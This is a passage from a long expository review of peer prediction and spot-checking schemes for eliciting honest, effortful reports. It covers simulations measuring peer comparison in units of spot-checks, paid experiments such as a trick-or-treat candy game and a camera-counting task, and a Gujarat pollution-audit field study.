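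There are two solutions, however. Either 70% of essays are good and students report honestly, or 30% are good and everyone reports the opposite. The buyer has to know which verdict is more common, which is the only ground truth the method uses. In tests on 14 sets of real forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that the resulting scores reflected forecasters' accuracy better than other scores that don't use the outcomes.

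Without gold questions, the estimate fails completely when students all rely on the same easily observed signal. Suppose 60% of essays are long and every student grades by length. Each student says "good" on 60% of essays, and any two or three students all say "good" on that same 60%. The equations then imply that students never make mistakes. Liu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and note that without ground truth, no mechanism can guarantee honest forecasts if people have side information they can coordinate on. A few gold questions would expose these students, since they would get half of them wrong. But if length is partly informative, gold questions don't solve the problem, because Ada and the stand-in still make the same mistakes.

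### Asking experts what careless reporters will say

Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchical scheme directly addresses signals that take little effort to get. They assume that people who know more also know what people who know less believe. For example, Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people guess Florida, and someone who knows the answer can predict that guess. Similarly, a student who has read an essay carefully can guess what grade it would get from someone who only looked at the grammar. People who know less can't make the reverse prediction, and the buyer can use this difference to tell expertise from carelessness.

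Students report their own grade and may also report the grades that less careful readers would give based on, for example, the grammar or the author's name. The buyer pays more for information that is harder to get. Agreement about quality counts only to the extent that the easier-to-get information doesn't explain it.

In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, evaluators judge quality correctly 70% of the time and style 90% of the time, and 80% of well-written essays are good. If the buyer compares well-written essays only with each other, two evaluators who judge quality agree on 58% of them, against 53% by chance. Two evaluators who judge style agree on 82%, but they earn nothing because chance agreement is also 82%, since all of these essays are well written and the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Judging quality raises agreement only 5 percentage points above chance, so the buyer has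 to pay a large amount per unit of excess agreement. If the effort of reading is equivalent to a payment of 0.06, that amount is about 1.2.

This scheme uses no checks, but in its simplest version for many tasks, the buyer has to know which signals are low-effort and which are valuable. Another version infers this hierarchy from the reports but needs a large number of tasks. The correction works for low-effort signals that the buyer knows about or that reporters reveal. If students secretly agree to call an essay good when its title has an even number of letters, their agreement has nothing to do with length or style, so it could pass for expert judgment. A buyer with a few trusted grades would detect this.

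### When the only reward is being selected

Sometimes reviewers are also competing for the prize, and it is the only reward the buyer can offer them. For example, some conferences ask everyone who submits a paper to review other people's. Reviewers may be tempted to give their rivals low scores, so designers have developed *strategyproof* rules, under which no one can improve their own chances by misreporting. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026) point out in *PeerBTS* that these rules also remove any reason to make an effort, because reviewers gain nothing by reading the other papers if their reviews can't affect whether their own paper gets in.

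They prove that no rule can treat reviewers alike, be strategyproof and reward effort if its only input is each reviewer's evaluation of the others. They extend the claim to rules under which honesty is merely an equilibrium, but that part is less convincing. A conference could give out some places by lottery and award the tickets using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. This requires only reviews, and it rewards effort as long as the other reviewers are careful.

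Their own solution also asks reviewers to predict what share of the other reviewers will approve each paper. The conference fills most places with an existing strategyproof rule and a few by a lottery that favors people whose reviews and predictions score well against other reviewers' answers. A paper can win in both ways, in which case the conference accepts fewer papers than planned. If the conference instead gave the lottery place to the next person in line, reviewers could gain by helping a strong rival win on merit, because that would remove the rival from the lottery.

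Honest reviewing is an equilibrium under this scheme, but the incentive is weak. In simulations, Lyon and colleagues found that accurate predictors got only about 20% more of the lottery than poor ones, even with settings chosen to make the gap large. The conference also selected fewer of the best papers as it gave more places to the lottery. In a pilot at a workshop with 60 reviewers, predictions of a paper's average score were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale. Reviewers can evidently predict each other to some extent, but the pilot didn't test whether a reward would make them read more carefully.

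Lyon and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme basically rewards reviewers for agreeing with the majority. If most reviewers favor famous authors, someone who looks only at the names can match their approvals and predict the approval rates without reading anything. A conference with some expert time could instead plant papers of known quality among the submissions. Lyon and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme for online courses, by Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues, that does this and pays graders a bonus for accuracy on the planted papers.

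## Simulations that measure peer prediction in units of spot-checks

A buyer deciding whether to hire an expert checker needs to know how much checking peer comparison could replace. Xu and colleagues measure this with *Spot Check Equivalence*, the share of items that a spot-checking scheme would have to verify to motivate effort as well as a given peer prediction rule. A rule with an equivalence of 0.4 motivates effort as well as checking 40% of the items, and a rule with an equivalence of zero does no better than paying at random.

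To calculate this number, the buyer needs a way to measure how well a scheme motivates people. Researchers have proposed three.

### Three yardsticks

The most direct measure is the smallest total payment to workers at which, when everyone works at a given level of effort, nobody gains by working slightly more or less. No payment may be negative, and average pay must at least compensate workers for their effort.

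The bill takes a lot of computing to estimate. Zhang and Schoenebeck therefore use *Sensitivity*, which compares the effect of effort on a score with the effect of luck:

Sensitivity = (rise in the average score per unit of effort) / (standard deviation of the score)

For example, suppose Ada's effort is the share of essays she reads, and she guesses the grades of the rest. A checker who is always right marks 25 of her essays. Reading everything instead of nothing raises her expected number of correct grades by 7.5, and the standard deviation is 2 when she reads everything, so the Sensitivity is 3.75. With 100 checks, the rise is 30 and the standard deviation is 4, so quadrupling the number of checks doubles the Sensitivity to 7.5.

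*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) starts from fairness instead of incentives. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. Students care whether the grade they actually received matches their work, and a rule that is fair on average doesn't guarantee that. Measurement integrity, in the version that Xu and colleagues use, is the expected correlation between people's scores and the true quality of their reports. This correlation is 0.5 if an infallible checker marks a quarter of everyone's essays, and 1 if the checker marks them all.

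### When the yardsticks coincide

Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

Sensitivity = Measurement Integrity / (standard deviation of report quality)

The standard deviation here is the variation in quality among workers who make the same effort. It depends on the workers and the tasks, not on how the buyer scores them, so a scoring rule that does better on one measure also does better on the other. Zhang and Schoenebeck had already shown that greater Sensitivity never increases the wage bill when pay depends on rank. All three measures therefore give the same Spot Check Equivalence.

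A little more effort shifts the whole distribution of quality upward, and the average score rises to the extent that scores follow quality. In an example with two workers competing for one prize, Xu and colleagues find that the necessary prize is inversely proportional to the correlation between score and quality, as long as the prize covers the cost of the work, so it has to double if the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

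The proof assumes that quality follows a normal distribution centered on the level of effort, and that more effort barely changes its spread. Scores must also be normally distributed for any given quality, and there must be enough workers for their scores to be effectively independent. The proof also assumes that effort affects scores only through quality, which fails if workers can agree with each other about something other than quality.

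### Fifty simulated workers

Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers sorting 500 items into four categories to test the measures without assuming normality and independence. Each worker labels 50 items, and five workers label each item. The error rates come from Mechanical Turk workers who classified the sentiment of tweets about the weather. With full effort, a simulated worker is right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the correct answer. With no effort, the worker picks a category at random. An effort of 0.6 mixes the two and gives about 55% accuracy.

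The cost of effort is its square, so an effort of 0.6 costs each worker 0.36, and the buyer must pay all 50 at least 18. Workers earn a fixed amount, C, for each co-worker they outscore and half as much for a tie. To find C, Xu and colleagues lower one worker's effort slightly and estimate over 5,000 runs how many fewer co-workers that worker beats. Then

C = (extra cost of a little more effort) / (extra co-workers beaten as a result)

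There are 1,225 pairs of workers, so the total bill is 1,225 × C. Treating scores as normally distributed, the published error rates imply roughly these bills at an effort of 0.6:

| Share of items checked | Total pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66 |
| 20% | 46 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 60% | 23 |
| 80% | 18.4 |
| 100% | 18 |

By the same calculation, output agreement needs a total of about 21.5 if the buyer compares each label with those of all four co-workers. This is between the totals for checking 60% and checking 80%.

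The simulation gave a similar result. At an effort of 0.6, output agreement and the peer truth serum both did better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated Agreement, Shnayder and colleagues' extension of chance correction to more than two answers, did as well as checking slightly less than 50% of the items, as did rules that pay for mutual information.

A scoring rule that Yuqing Kong proposed in 2020 did poorly despite strong theoretical guarantees. It splits the items that two workers share into two halves, tabulates their answers in each half and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor performance to noise in these scores. Part of the problem may be that workers share too few items. With four categories, the score is always zero unless two workers share at least eight items, and workers in a random assignment of this size share about four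 on average.

### Why low effort makes peer comparison weak

Xu and colleagues found that peer prediction is worth few spot-checks when all workers make little effort, but that its value rises quickly as effort increases. Low effort makes the workers' answers mostly noise but doesn't make an expert's answer any less reliable.

The essay example shows how large this effect is. If students are right with probability a, and the instructor compares each grade with those of k classmates, the Spot Check Equivalence of output agreement is

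(2a − 1)² / [1/k + (2a − 1)²]

This assumes that an infallible checker would mark the same share of every student's essays, and that students who don't read an essay guess independently. The results are:

| Share of essays that students read | Compared with one classmate | Compared with four classmates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 59% |
| 80% | 19% | 48% |
| 60% | 11% | 34% |
| 40% | 5% | 19% |
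| 20% | 1% | 5% |

Peer comparison is therefore better at keeping a diligent crowd diligent than at improving a lazy one.

Real checkers make mistakes, which makes peer comparison more competitive with spot-checking. If the assistant is right only 90% of the time, comparing Ada with four careful classmates on every essay gives a slightly higher Sensitivity than comparing her with the assistant on every essay.

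Xu and colleagues also varied the number of tasks per worker from 5 to 50. The spot-checking equivalence of output agreement and the peer truth serum stayed the same, while that of Correlated Agreement and the mutual-information rules rose significantly. Those rules have to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs together, and four categories give 16 possible pairs, too many to estimate reliably from a few tasks. Output agreement only counts matches, so extra tasks improve it at the same rate as they improve spot-checking.

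This is discouraging for peer grading, where students typically grade three to six submissions per assignment, according to Burrell and Schoenebeck. Using simulations and real peer-grading data, they found that standard peer prediction rules mostly measured the quality of students' grading no better than simple baselines did. Adding a statistical model of how graders make mistakes helped in some cases.

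### Reconciling 20% with 60%

In an earlier simulation by Zhang and Schoenebeck, peer prediction was equivalent to much less spot-checking. They simulated 52 workers and 1,000 tasks, with 100 tasks per worker, and took error rates from the tweets and from a set of chemists' ratings. Xu and colleagues report that when effort was reasonably high, the peer prediction rules were about as sensitive as checking 20% of the tasks.

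Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap, at least for output agreement. Zhang and Schoenebeck compare a worker with one randomly chosen co-worker at a time and score spot-checks by the worker's accuracy on the checked tasks. With the tweet error rates and an effort of 0.6, that method gives an equivalence of about 18%. Comparing each label with those of all four co-workers raises it to 45–48%, depending on the yardstick.

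The rest seems to come from a weakness in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues give every unchecked item a score of zero. The choice of this constant matters, although they write that it doesn't, if the checker draws items at random from the whole pool. Some workers then get more checks than others and can win because each extra check is another chance to score. This makes spot-checking look worse than it is and raises the equivalence of output agreement to between 63% and 66%.

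The buyer can remove this noise at no cost by giving unchecked items the average score of a checked item. Checking 42% of the items then measures workers about as well as checking 60% did before. The 60% figure therefore overstates the value of peer prediction, though a method that measured workers as well as checking 45% of the items would still save a buyer a lot of expert time.

### Paying by rank

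All of these wage bills depend on paying by rank, which satisfies the limited-liability constraint because the lowest prize can be zero. In Zhang and Schoenebeck's simulations, paying in proportion to scores was far more expensive. For some mutual-information rules, whose scores have no lower limit, the payments were hundreds or thousands of times the cost of the workers' effort. Paying by rank came close to the minimum over a wide range of effort levels.

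*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) derives a condition much like the one for spot-checks, but for two reviewers competing for a bonus. A reviewer prefers to work hard, whatever the other does, if the bonus multiplied by the smallest possible gain in the chance of winning is at least the payment the reviewer would need for the effort. The result requires that effort always raise the chance of winning.

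A tournament can also leave workers worse off than if they had not taken part. Zhang and Schoenebeck give the example of ten workers who each put in $10 of effort to compete for a single prize of $80, and so lose $2 each on average. The buyer can't just raise the prize, because that would change how hard people work, but can spread the money more widely, for instance by giving equal prizes to everyone above a certain rank. If workers particularly dislike losses, the best scheme pays a middle group just enough to cover their effort and gives the top worker a bonus.

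### Gambling for the top prize

When only the highest scores win, a worker may prefer a score that varies widely to one that is higher on average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the peer truth serum has this problem. It gives the highest score for agreement on the rarest answer, so a worker who always gives that answer has the best chance of getting the maximum score on any one item.

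Suppose 20% of grades are "bad", and two careful readers both say "bad" on 10% of essays and both say "good" on 70%. The rule pays 5 points for agreeing on "bad" and 1.25 for agreeing on "good". Over five essays, a careful reader expects 6.9 points, while someone who writes "bad" on everything without reading expects only 5. But if a prize requires 15 points, the careful reader has a 0.9% chance of winning it and the non-reader has a 5.8% chance. The non-reader's advantage disappears with enough essays, such as 50, because the careful reader's higher average then matters more than luck.

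Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest adding noise to scores. A buyer can also hold a lottery in which a higher score gives a worker a better chance of winning one fixed prize. Because the worker can only win or lose, the worker does best by maximizing the expected score. The lottery adds luck, which reduces Sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues recover some Sensitivity by dividing the tasks into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

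They also propose *enforced agreement* for tasks with two answers. The buyer decides in advance how many of each answer a worker's reports should contain, such as half "good" and half "bad". If Ada says "good" too often, the buyer randomly changes the surplus to "bad" before comparing her with a classmate, so she gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. In their simulations, enforced agreement was more sensitive than the other rules with the same guarantee in most two-answer settings. The guarantee doesn't hold for tasks with three or more answers.

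### What the simulated workers cannot do

The assumption that workers honestly report what they see is fairly reasonable for output agreement with the tweet error rates and an effort of 0.6. In that case, the category a worker sees is always the one a co-worker is most likely to report. Zhang and colleagues show that a worker whose co-workers are honest then can't improve the distribution of their own score by lying. The assumption is harder to defend for other rules and other data. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that the rules with the highest Measurement Integrity were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting.

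The simulated workers are also equally skilled and dislike effort equally. Real workers differ, and a weak worker with little hope of a prize may give up. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) tests how differences in ability affect effort, using data on darts players. In its basic model, both contestants try less hard as the gap in ability grows, but the stronger players in the data didn't behave this way. Unequal skill may therefore weaken tournament incentives less than the theory predicts.

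A more serious limitation is that the simulation gives careless workers no low-effort signal to agree on. In the essay example, suppose every student reads 60% of the essays and grades the rest by length, which they all perceive identically and which is unrelated to quality. Ada then agrees with a classmate 61% of the time when she reads an essay and 70% of the time when she grades by length. More effort now lowers her score, so the Sensitivity of output agreement is negative. With four classmates and independent guessing, its equivalence was 34%.

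Measurement Integrity doesn't reveal that output agreement rewards students for reading less. Among students who all read 60% of the essays, the correlation between score and accuracy is still about 0.44, because those who grade more accurately also agree more with the classmates who read the essays. An instructor who relied on that correlation would conclude that output agreement was as useful as spot-checking about 20% of the essays.

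Estimating Sensitivity directly can miss it too. Xu and colleagues propose a method that needs no ground truth. The buyer replaces some of a worker's answers with random ones and measures how far the score falls. This works if careless workers answer at random. If they grade by length instead, the buyer would have to substitute grades based on length, which requires knowing which signal the workers were using.

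## Laboratory and online experiments with paid participants

Paid participants can study the payment rule before they report, unlike simulated workers, which researchers program to report what they see. If the rule rewards agreement, participants may find something easier to agree on than the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment to test whether they do. Alice Gao also led the later work on combining peer prediction with spot-checks.

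### Candy, a clown and four payment rules

Workers on Mechanical Turk played children trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but one gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player secretly gets one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each player according to that player's claim and the claims of the others. The instructions told players that they could claim either candy.

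Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see the payment table and a summary of the group's earlier claims. Everyone received $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. Not counting a pilot, 1,988 workers took part. Some played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of these told the truth throughout the game.

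The other players faced one of four peer prediction rules:

| Rule | Pay if all tell the truth | Pay if all make the same claim | What groups were doing by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player on M&M's pays 1.50, on gummy bears 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 46% all claimed M&M's, at most 5% all told the truth |
| Matching on either candy pays 1.50 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% all claimed gummy bears, under 4% all told the truth |
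| Four players, and anyone can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% settled into a three-against-one pattern, none all told the truth |
| Four players, and unanimity pays almost nothing | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% all claimed M&M's, none all told the truth |

Under the first rule, if everyone else is honest, a player holding a gummy bear does best to say so, earning 0.90 on average compared with 0.57 for lying. But lying pays more once more than about 21% of the other players always claim M&M's. A third of the players did this from the first round to the last, so honest players earned less than they could have by lying. Players averaged 1.13 per round, compared with the 0.91 they could have expected if everyone had been honest.

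The second rule paid the same for both candies, which was supposed to make coordination harder. Players instead coordinated on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of candies), and some gave this as their reason in the exit survey.

The last two rules pay most to a player who agrees with exactly two of the three others. These rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the table rewarded.

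The finding that no group of four reached the truthful equilibrium makes truthfulness look rarer than it was, because a group counted only if all its members were truthful. About 20% of players told the truth throughout under the third rule. If such players were scattered at random, all four members of a group would be truthful in about one game in 600. Even if two-thirds of players were truthful, as under flat pay, only a fifth of groups would qualify. Comparing individuals is fairer. Two-thirds of them were truthful throughout under flat pay, compared with between 15% and 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Part of this very large difference could come from seeing other players' claims, which the flat-pay players never did, rather than from the payment rule.

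### Honesty without effort

Players in the candy game learn the truth by looking at the screen, so the experiment tests whether peer prediction makes people honest but not whether it makes them put in effort. Gao, Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that flat pay did well because telling the truth was the easiest thing to do. In a class where reading an essay takes half an hour, the easiest option under flat pay is to rate every essay "good" without reading it.

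Kong and colleagues add that the players saw only the payoffs and nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have every reason to say so. The complaint is reasonable, but under the first rule, a surveyor who says "honesty pays best if everyone is honest" omits that players earn even more if everyone claims M&M's.

Boi Faltings's group, which invented the peer truth serum, raises another objection. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) argue that repeated play with the same partners is far from normal crowdwork, where people rarely know who else is doing a task. In their own experiment, unlike in the candy game, workers had to make an effort and had no partners to learn from.

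### Counting cameras with a misleading hint

Workers looked at a photograph of a crowd and counted the cameras, phones and binoculars, of which there were 34. Some workers first read that such images contain 60 devices on average, others read that they contain 34, and others got no hint. Each combination of hint and payment rule ran in two batches of 50 tasks on Mechanical Turk, and all the rules were meant to pay about five cents. The researchers measured how far the average answer was from 34:

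| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat five cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Bonus for matching another worker, within one | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

In this version, the peer truth serum paid a one-cent bonus for matching someone near the hinted number and six cents for matching someone anywhere else. With the misleading hint, this scheme cut the error by about 85% compared with flat pay, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The simple matching bonus also did better than flat pay, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

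The size of the improvement depends on which flat-pay group is used for comparison. Faltings and colleagues also ran a version that paid a flat one cent, and with the misleading hint its error was 2.8, half that of the five-cent version. Nothing in theory explains why workers should count better for less money, so differences of two or three devices may be mostly noise. The workers may also have differed between groups, because the researchers opened only one version of the task at a time.

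A more basic problem for a buyer who wants to use this rule is that the researchers knew the hint was wrong and set the payments to push against it. When the hint was right, the same payments rewarded people for agreeing on a wrong answer. Workers didn't take advantage of this (their error was 2.2), which suggests they were counting rather than calculating their best reply.

The misleading hint is also the closest thing in these experiments to a signal that workers can agree on without doing the task. Every worker knew the number 60, and two workers who both wrote it down would have earned the matching bonus without counting anything. If everyone had written 60, the average answer would have been off by 26. It was off by 3.3, so the hint moved it only an eighth of the way. This is mildly encouraging for peer prediction, but the workers did the task once, for four cents, and never saw anyone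 else's answers. In the candy game, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's was only 8% at the start and took 20 rounds to reach 46%.

### Rules that participants don't understand

The worst results in the counting experiment came from the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Under this rule, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than people predicted. Workers under this rule made larger errors than those on flat pay, whatever the hint. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%.

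The same rule, the Bayesian truth serum, has done well when researchers didn't try to explain it. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, and Gao, Mao and colleagues report that more of them admitted it when the rule determined their reward. The researchers told the psychologists that the method came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded the truth, but didn't show them how the scoring worked. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, call this the "intimidation method". The result is evidence that people respond to a credible statement that honesty is rewarded, but it provides little evidence about whether the formula itself gives them a reason to be honest. The effect may not last among workers who do hundreds of tasks and discuss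 them with each other.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) is often cited in favor of peer-consistency incentives. Shaw and colleagues tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers who classified the content of a website. The workers did better than chance, but their performance varied a lot with the difficulty of the question. According to Faltings and colleagues, schemes based on agreement were the most effective, and Shaw and colleagues concluded that thinking about how others would respond makes people more objective. If that explains the result, a buyer might get some of the benefit just by asking workers to think about other people's answers.

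### Learning the common answers from the workers

The peer truth serum in the counting experiment required the buyer to know in advance which answer people would be biased toward. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, remove this requirement by estimating how common each answer is from the workers' own reports on similar tasks. If R is the share of all reports that give a certain answer, a worker who gives that answer and matches a randomly chosen peer earns

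1/R − 1

and a worker who doesn't match loses 1. (The buyer can multiply both amounts by any constant.)

In their example, 40 reports on ten tasks include 20 of answer *a* and four of answer *d*. Matching on *a* pays 1, matching on *d* pays 9, and a mismatch loses 1. Someone who writes *d* without looking at the task matches 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 = 0. Someone who looks at a task and finds that the answer is *a* can expect about 75% of peers to agree, which gives an average reward of 0.5. As under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the blind agreement that paid well in the candy game earns nothing on average.

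Radanovic and colleagues applied the rule to peer grading and to data collection by volunteers with sensors, and report that the results agree with the theory. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who are critical of peer prediction, list this experiment among those in which people reported truthfully. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, they call the overall experimental evidence mixed.

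Their objection about low-effort signals still applies, because students who all grade by length would earn more under this rule than careful readers. Even if participants don't coordinate on such a signal in an experiment, students might after a term of grading together.

### Verification and peer comparison on the same task

Few experiments pay some people for accuracy and others for agreement on the same task, and their results don't all favor the same approach. Most experiments, including the trial by Goel and Faltings with 129 workers, compare a new payment rule with flat pay or a vague promise of a bonus.

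In 2013, Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. Radanovic and colleagues report that a bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker raised accuracy more than a bonus based on a gold standard. This is surprising, since a gold standard is more reliable than another worker's answer. But the task favors peer comparison, because careful workers tend to reach the same number and someone who hasn't counted has little idea what a partner will write.

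In Roth and Rigol's *Paying for the Truth* (2016), farmers in India reported on their neighbors, knowing that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Without payment for accuracy, the farmers lied in favor of family and friends. Some farmers were then paid based on later verification, and others under a form of the Bayesian truth serum designed for small groups. Both kinds of payment improved accuracy by a similar amount. Roth and Rigol call this reassuring because peer prediction methods like the truth serum are much easier to carry out than verification.

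An early draft by Rigol, Hussam and Roth describes a related experiment on community members' reports about each other. Accuracy fell by a third when cash grants depended on the reports, and paying members by peer prediction fully offset the loss. The published version's appendix, *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021), lists 274 groups of three to six members. It also contains a corrigendum from August 2023, so the draft's exact figures may no longer hold.

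In both Indian experiments, participants knew the answer and had a reason to lie, and the farmers were already lying. This probably explains much of the contrast with the candy game, where players had no reason to lie until the payment rule created one. Peer prediction therefore had little room to improve honesty in the candy game and much more room to reduce it.

In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) built an opinion polling website that used both peer prediction and prediction markets, in which people trade bets that pay out once the outcome is known. They found that peer prediction can perform about as well as the markets, and it also works for questions whose answers will never be known.

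### The clearest test of effort

Baillon and colleagues measured effort directly in an experiment with 210 American students recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each student saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and had to pick the "actual" box in each pair. They could guess, or they could first count the zeros in a grid of digits to see one ball drawn from the actual box. Everyone received £3.25. One group got nothing more, a second won 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one, and a third faced *peer betting*.

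A peer bet pays the difference between the share of other people who pick a box and the share expected beforehand. One pair of boxes held 120 yellow balls and 80 blue ones in total, so the expected shares were 60% for the mostly yellow box and 40% for the other. If 82% of the others picked the mostly yellow box, a participant who also picked it won 22p and one who picked the other box lost 22p. Unlike output agreement, this doesn't favor the answer that is more common to begin with.

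Compared with flat pay, accuracy pay raised the share of tasks on which people did the counting by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 33), and peer betting raised it by 16 (5 to 27). Controlling for age, sex and other differences reduced the peer betting estimate to 14. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the two is uncertain, but both clearly did better than flat pay, which is the reverse of the candy result.

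Theory would predict a gap between accuracy pay and peer betting. Suppose the yellow box in this pair holds 80 yellow balls out of 100. Looking at a ball raises the chance of a correct pick from 50% to 70%. Under accuracy pay, that increase is worth 8p whatever other people do. Under peer betting, it is worth 8p if everyone else looks. But if half of them skip the counting and guess in a ratio of 60 to 40, the bonus for the right box falls from 20p to 10p and looking is worth only 4p.

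The accuracy group had every pick checked, which no buyer of reports could afford. A buyer could keep the average bonus the same by checking one pick in five and raising the stake from 20p to £1. This experiment didn't test whether people work as hard for an occasional £1 as for a regular 20p.

Baillon and colleagues also used peer betting in a survey of British residents during the pandemic, with eight questions about breaches of the Covid-19 guidance. More people admitted breaches under peer betting than when they were paid a flat fee. Nobody could check the answers, so the higher rate is an improvement only if people were underreporting, which is plausible.

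### Where the experiments disagree

Whether peer payments help seems to depend most on whether the task requires effort. When people can easily report the truth and have no reason to hide it, most answer honestly for flat pay, and a bonus for agreement gives them a payment rule to exploit. Flat pay leaves more room for improvement when the truth takes effort to find or is embarrassing to report, and peer payments usually help in those cases.

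Repetition also matters, because participants need time to find the uninformative equilibria. Players in the candy game had 20 or 30 rounds, fixed partners and a record of past claims, while the counting workers and the Prolific students had none of these. Peer betting could also reward coordination. If 95% of participants had picked the box with an expected share of 40%, they would each have won 55p, far more than an honest participant could expect, but they had no obvious way to arrange this. Students who grade each other every week, or labelers who share an online forum, are more like the candy players in this respect.

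Understanding the payment rule has no consistent effect. Almost four-fifths of those who took the candy game's quiz passed, and the players then used what they had learned to coordinate. Workers paid under the Bayesian truth serum were confused and did badly without coordinating. Clear rules help the buyer when honesty is visibly the best-paid option, as it was for most participants in peer betting, and otherwise help the workers.

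None of these experiments measures how many spot-checks peer comparison can replace, and few experiments combine the two. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2020 trial of long-term forecasting in which one group's reward combined a proper scoring rule with Correlated Agreement. The Mechanical Turk forecasters did worse than random guessing in every group, so the trial is not evidence for or against any of the payment rules.

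### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would need a task that takes real effort and has answers the researchers know, such as the ball-drawing task. It would vary the checking rate, say 0%, 10% and 25%, and pay for unchecked items either a flat amount or by peer comparison. It would also vary whether participants see an easily noticed feature unrelated to the answer, such as a colored border around one of the boxes. If workers coordinate on such features, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown worry, adding peer pay at a 25% checking rate should reduce effort when the border is there. If Xu and colleagues are right that real workers don't, adding peer pay should increase effort with or without the border.

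That makes 12 groups. Baillon and colleagues had about 70 people in each of theirs, which gave each comparison with flat pay a standard error of five percentage points. They found a gap of seven points between accuracy pay and peer betting. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about four times as many people per group, or about 3,400 across all 12. Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited a similar number, 3,533, including those in their pilot.

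The participants would also have to play many rounds. Half the groups would keep the same partners and half would get new ones each round, which doubles the number of people needed. Without the repetition, a finding that nobody graded by the border would be hard to interpret, because participants might not have had time to learn what paid, as the players in the candy experiment needed to. The researchers would also have to record the total cost per careful report, including the expert's time, since a scheme can raise effort simply by paying more.

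## Audits and peer agreement in practice

Nobody has run that experiment in the field either, but several governments have varied how closely they check people with real money at stake. The reporters in these studies were auditors, village officials and taxpayers, and most had a stronger motive to misreport than avoiding work. None was paid by peer prediction. The nearest equivalent outside the laboratory is a kind of voting used to settle bets, which has a much shorter and messier record.

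### Auditors hired by the plants they inspect

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures emissions from the plant's drains and chimneys. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably reporting numbers without taking all the measurements, so the reports suffered from too little effort as well as dishonesty.

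Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again, without warning, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
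- In the second year, the fee depended on how close an auditor's readings were to the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last two parts amount to spot-checking with a trusted report that is noisy, because a plant's emissions change from day to day. They also follow the advice to judge a reporter on many checks together. A team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a busy team working only under the new rules could expect about nine of its 45 visits to be rechecked.

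The readings for soot show how auditors had been cheating. They seldom reported a very clean plant, which would have been hard to believe, and instead put most plants just inside the legal limit:

| Share of soot readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors passed 93% of plants on soot, while the colleges found 59% of them over the limit. A regulator who compared the auditors only with each other would have seen nothing wrong, because two auditors who each pass 93% of plants must agree on at least 86% of them.

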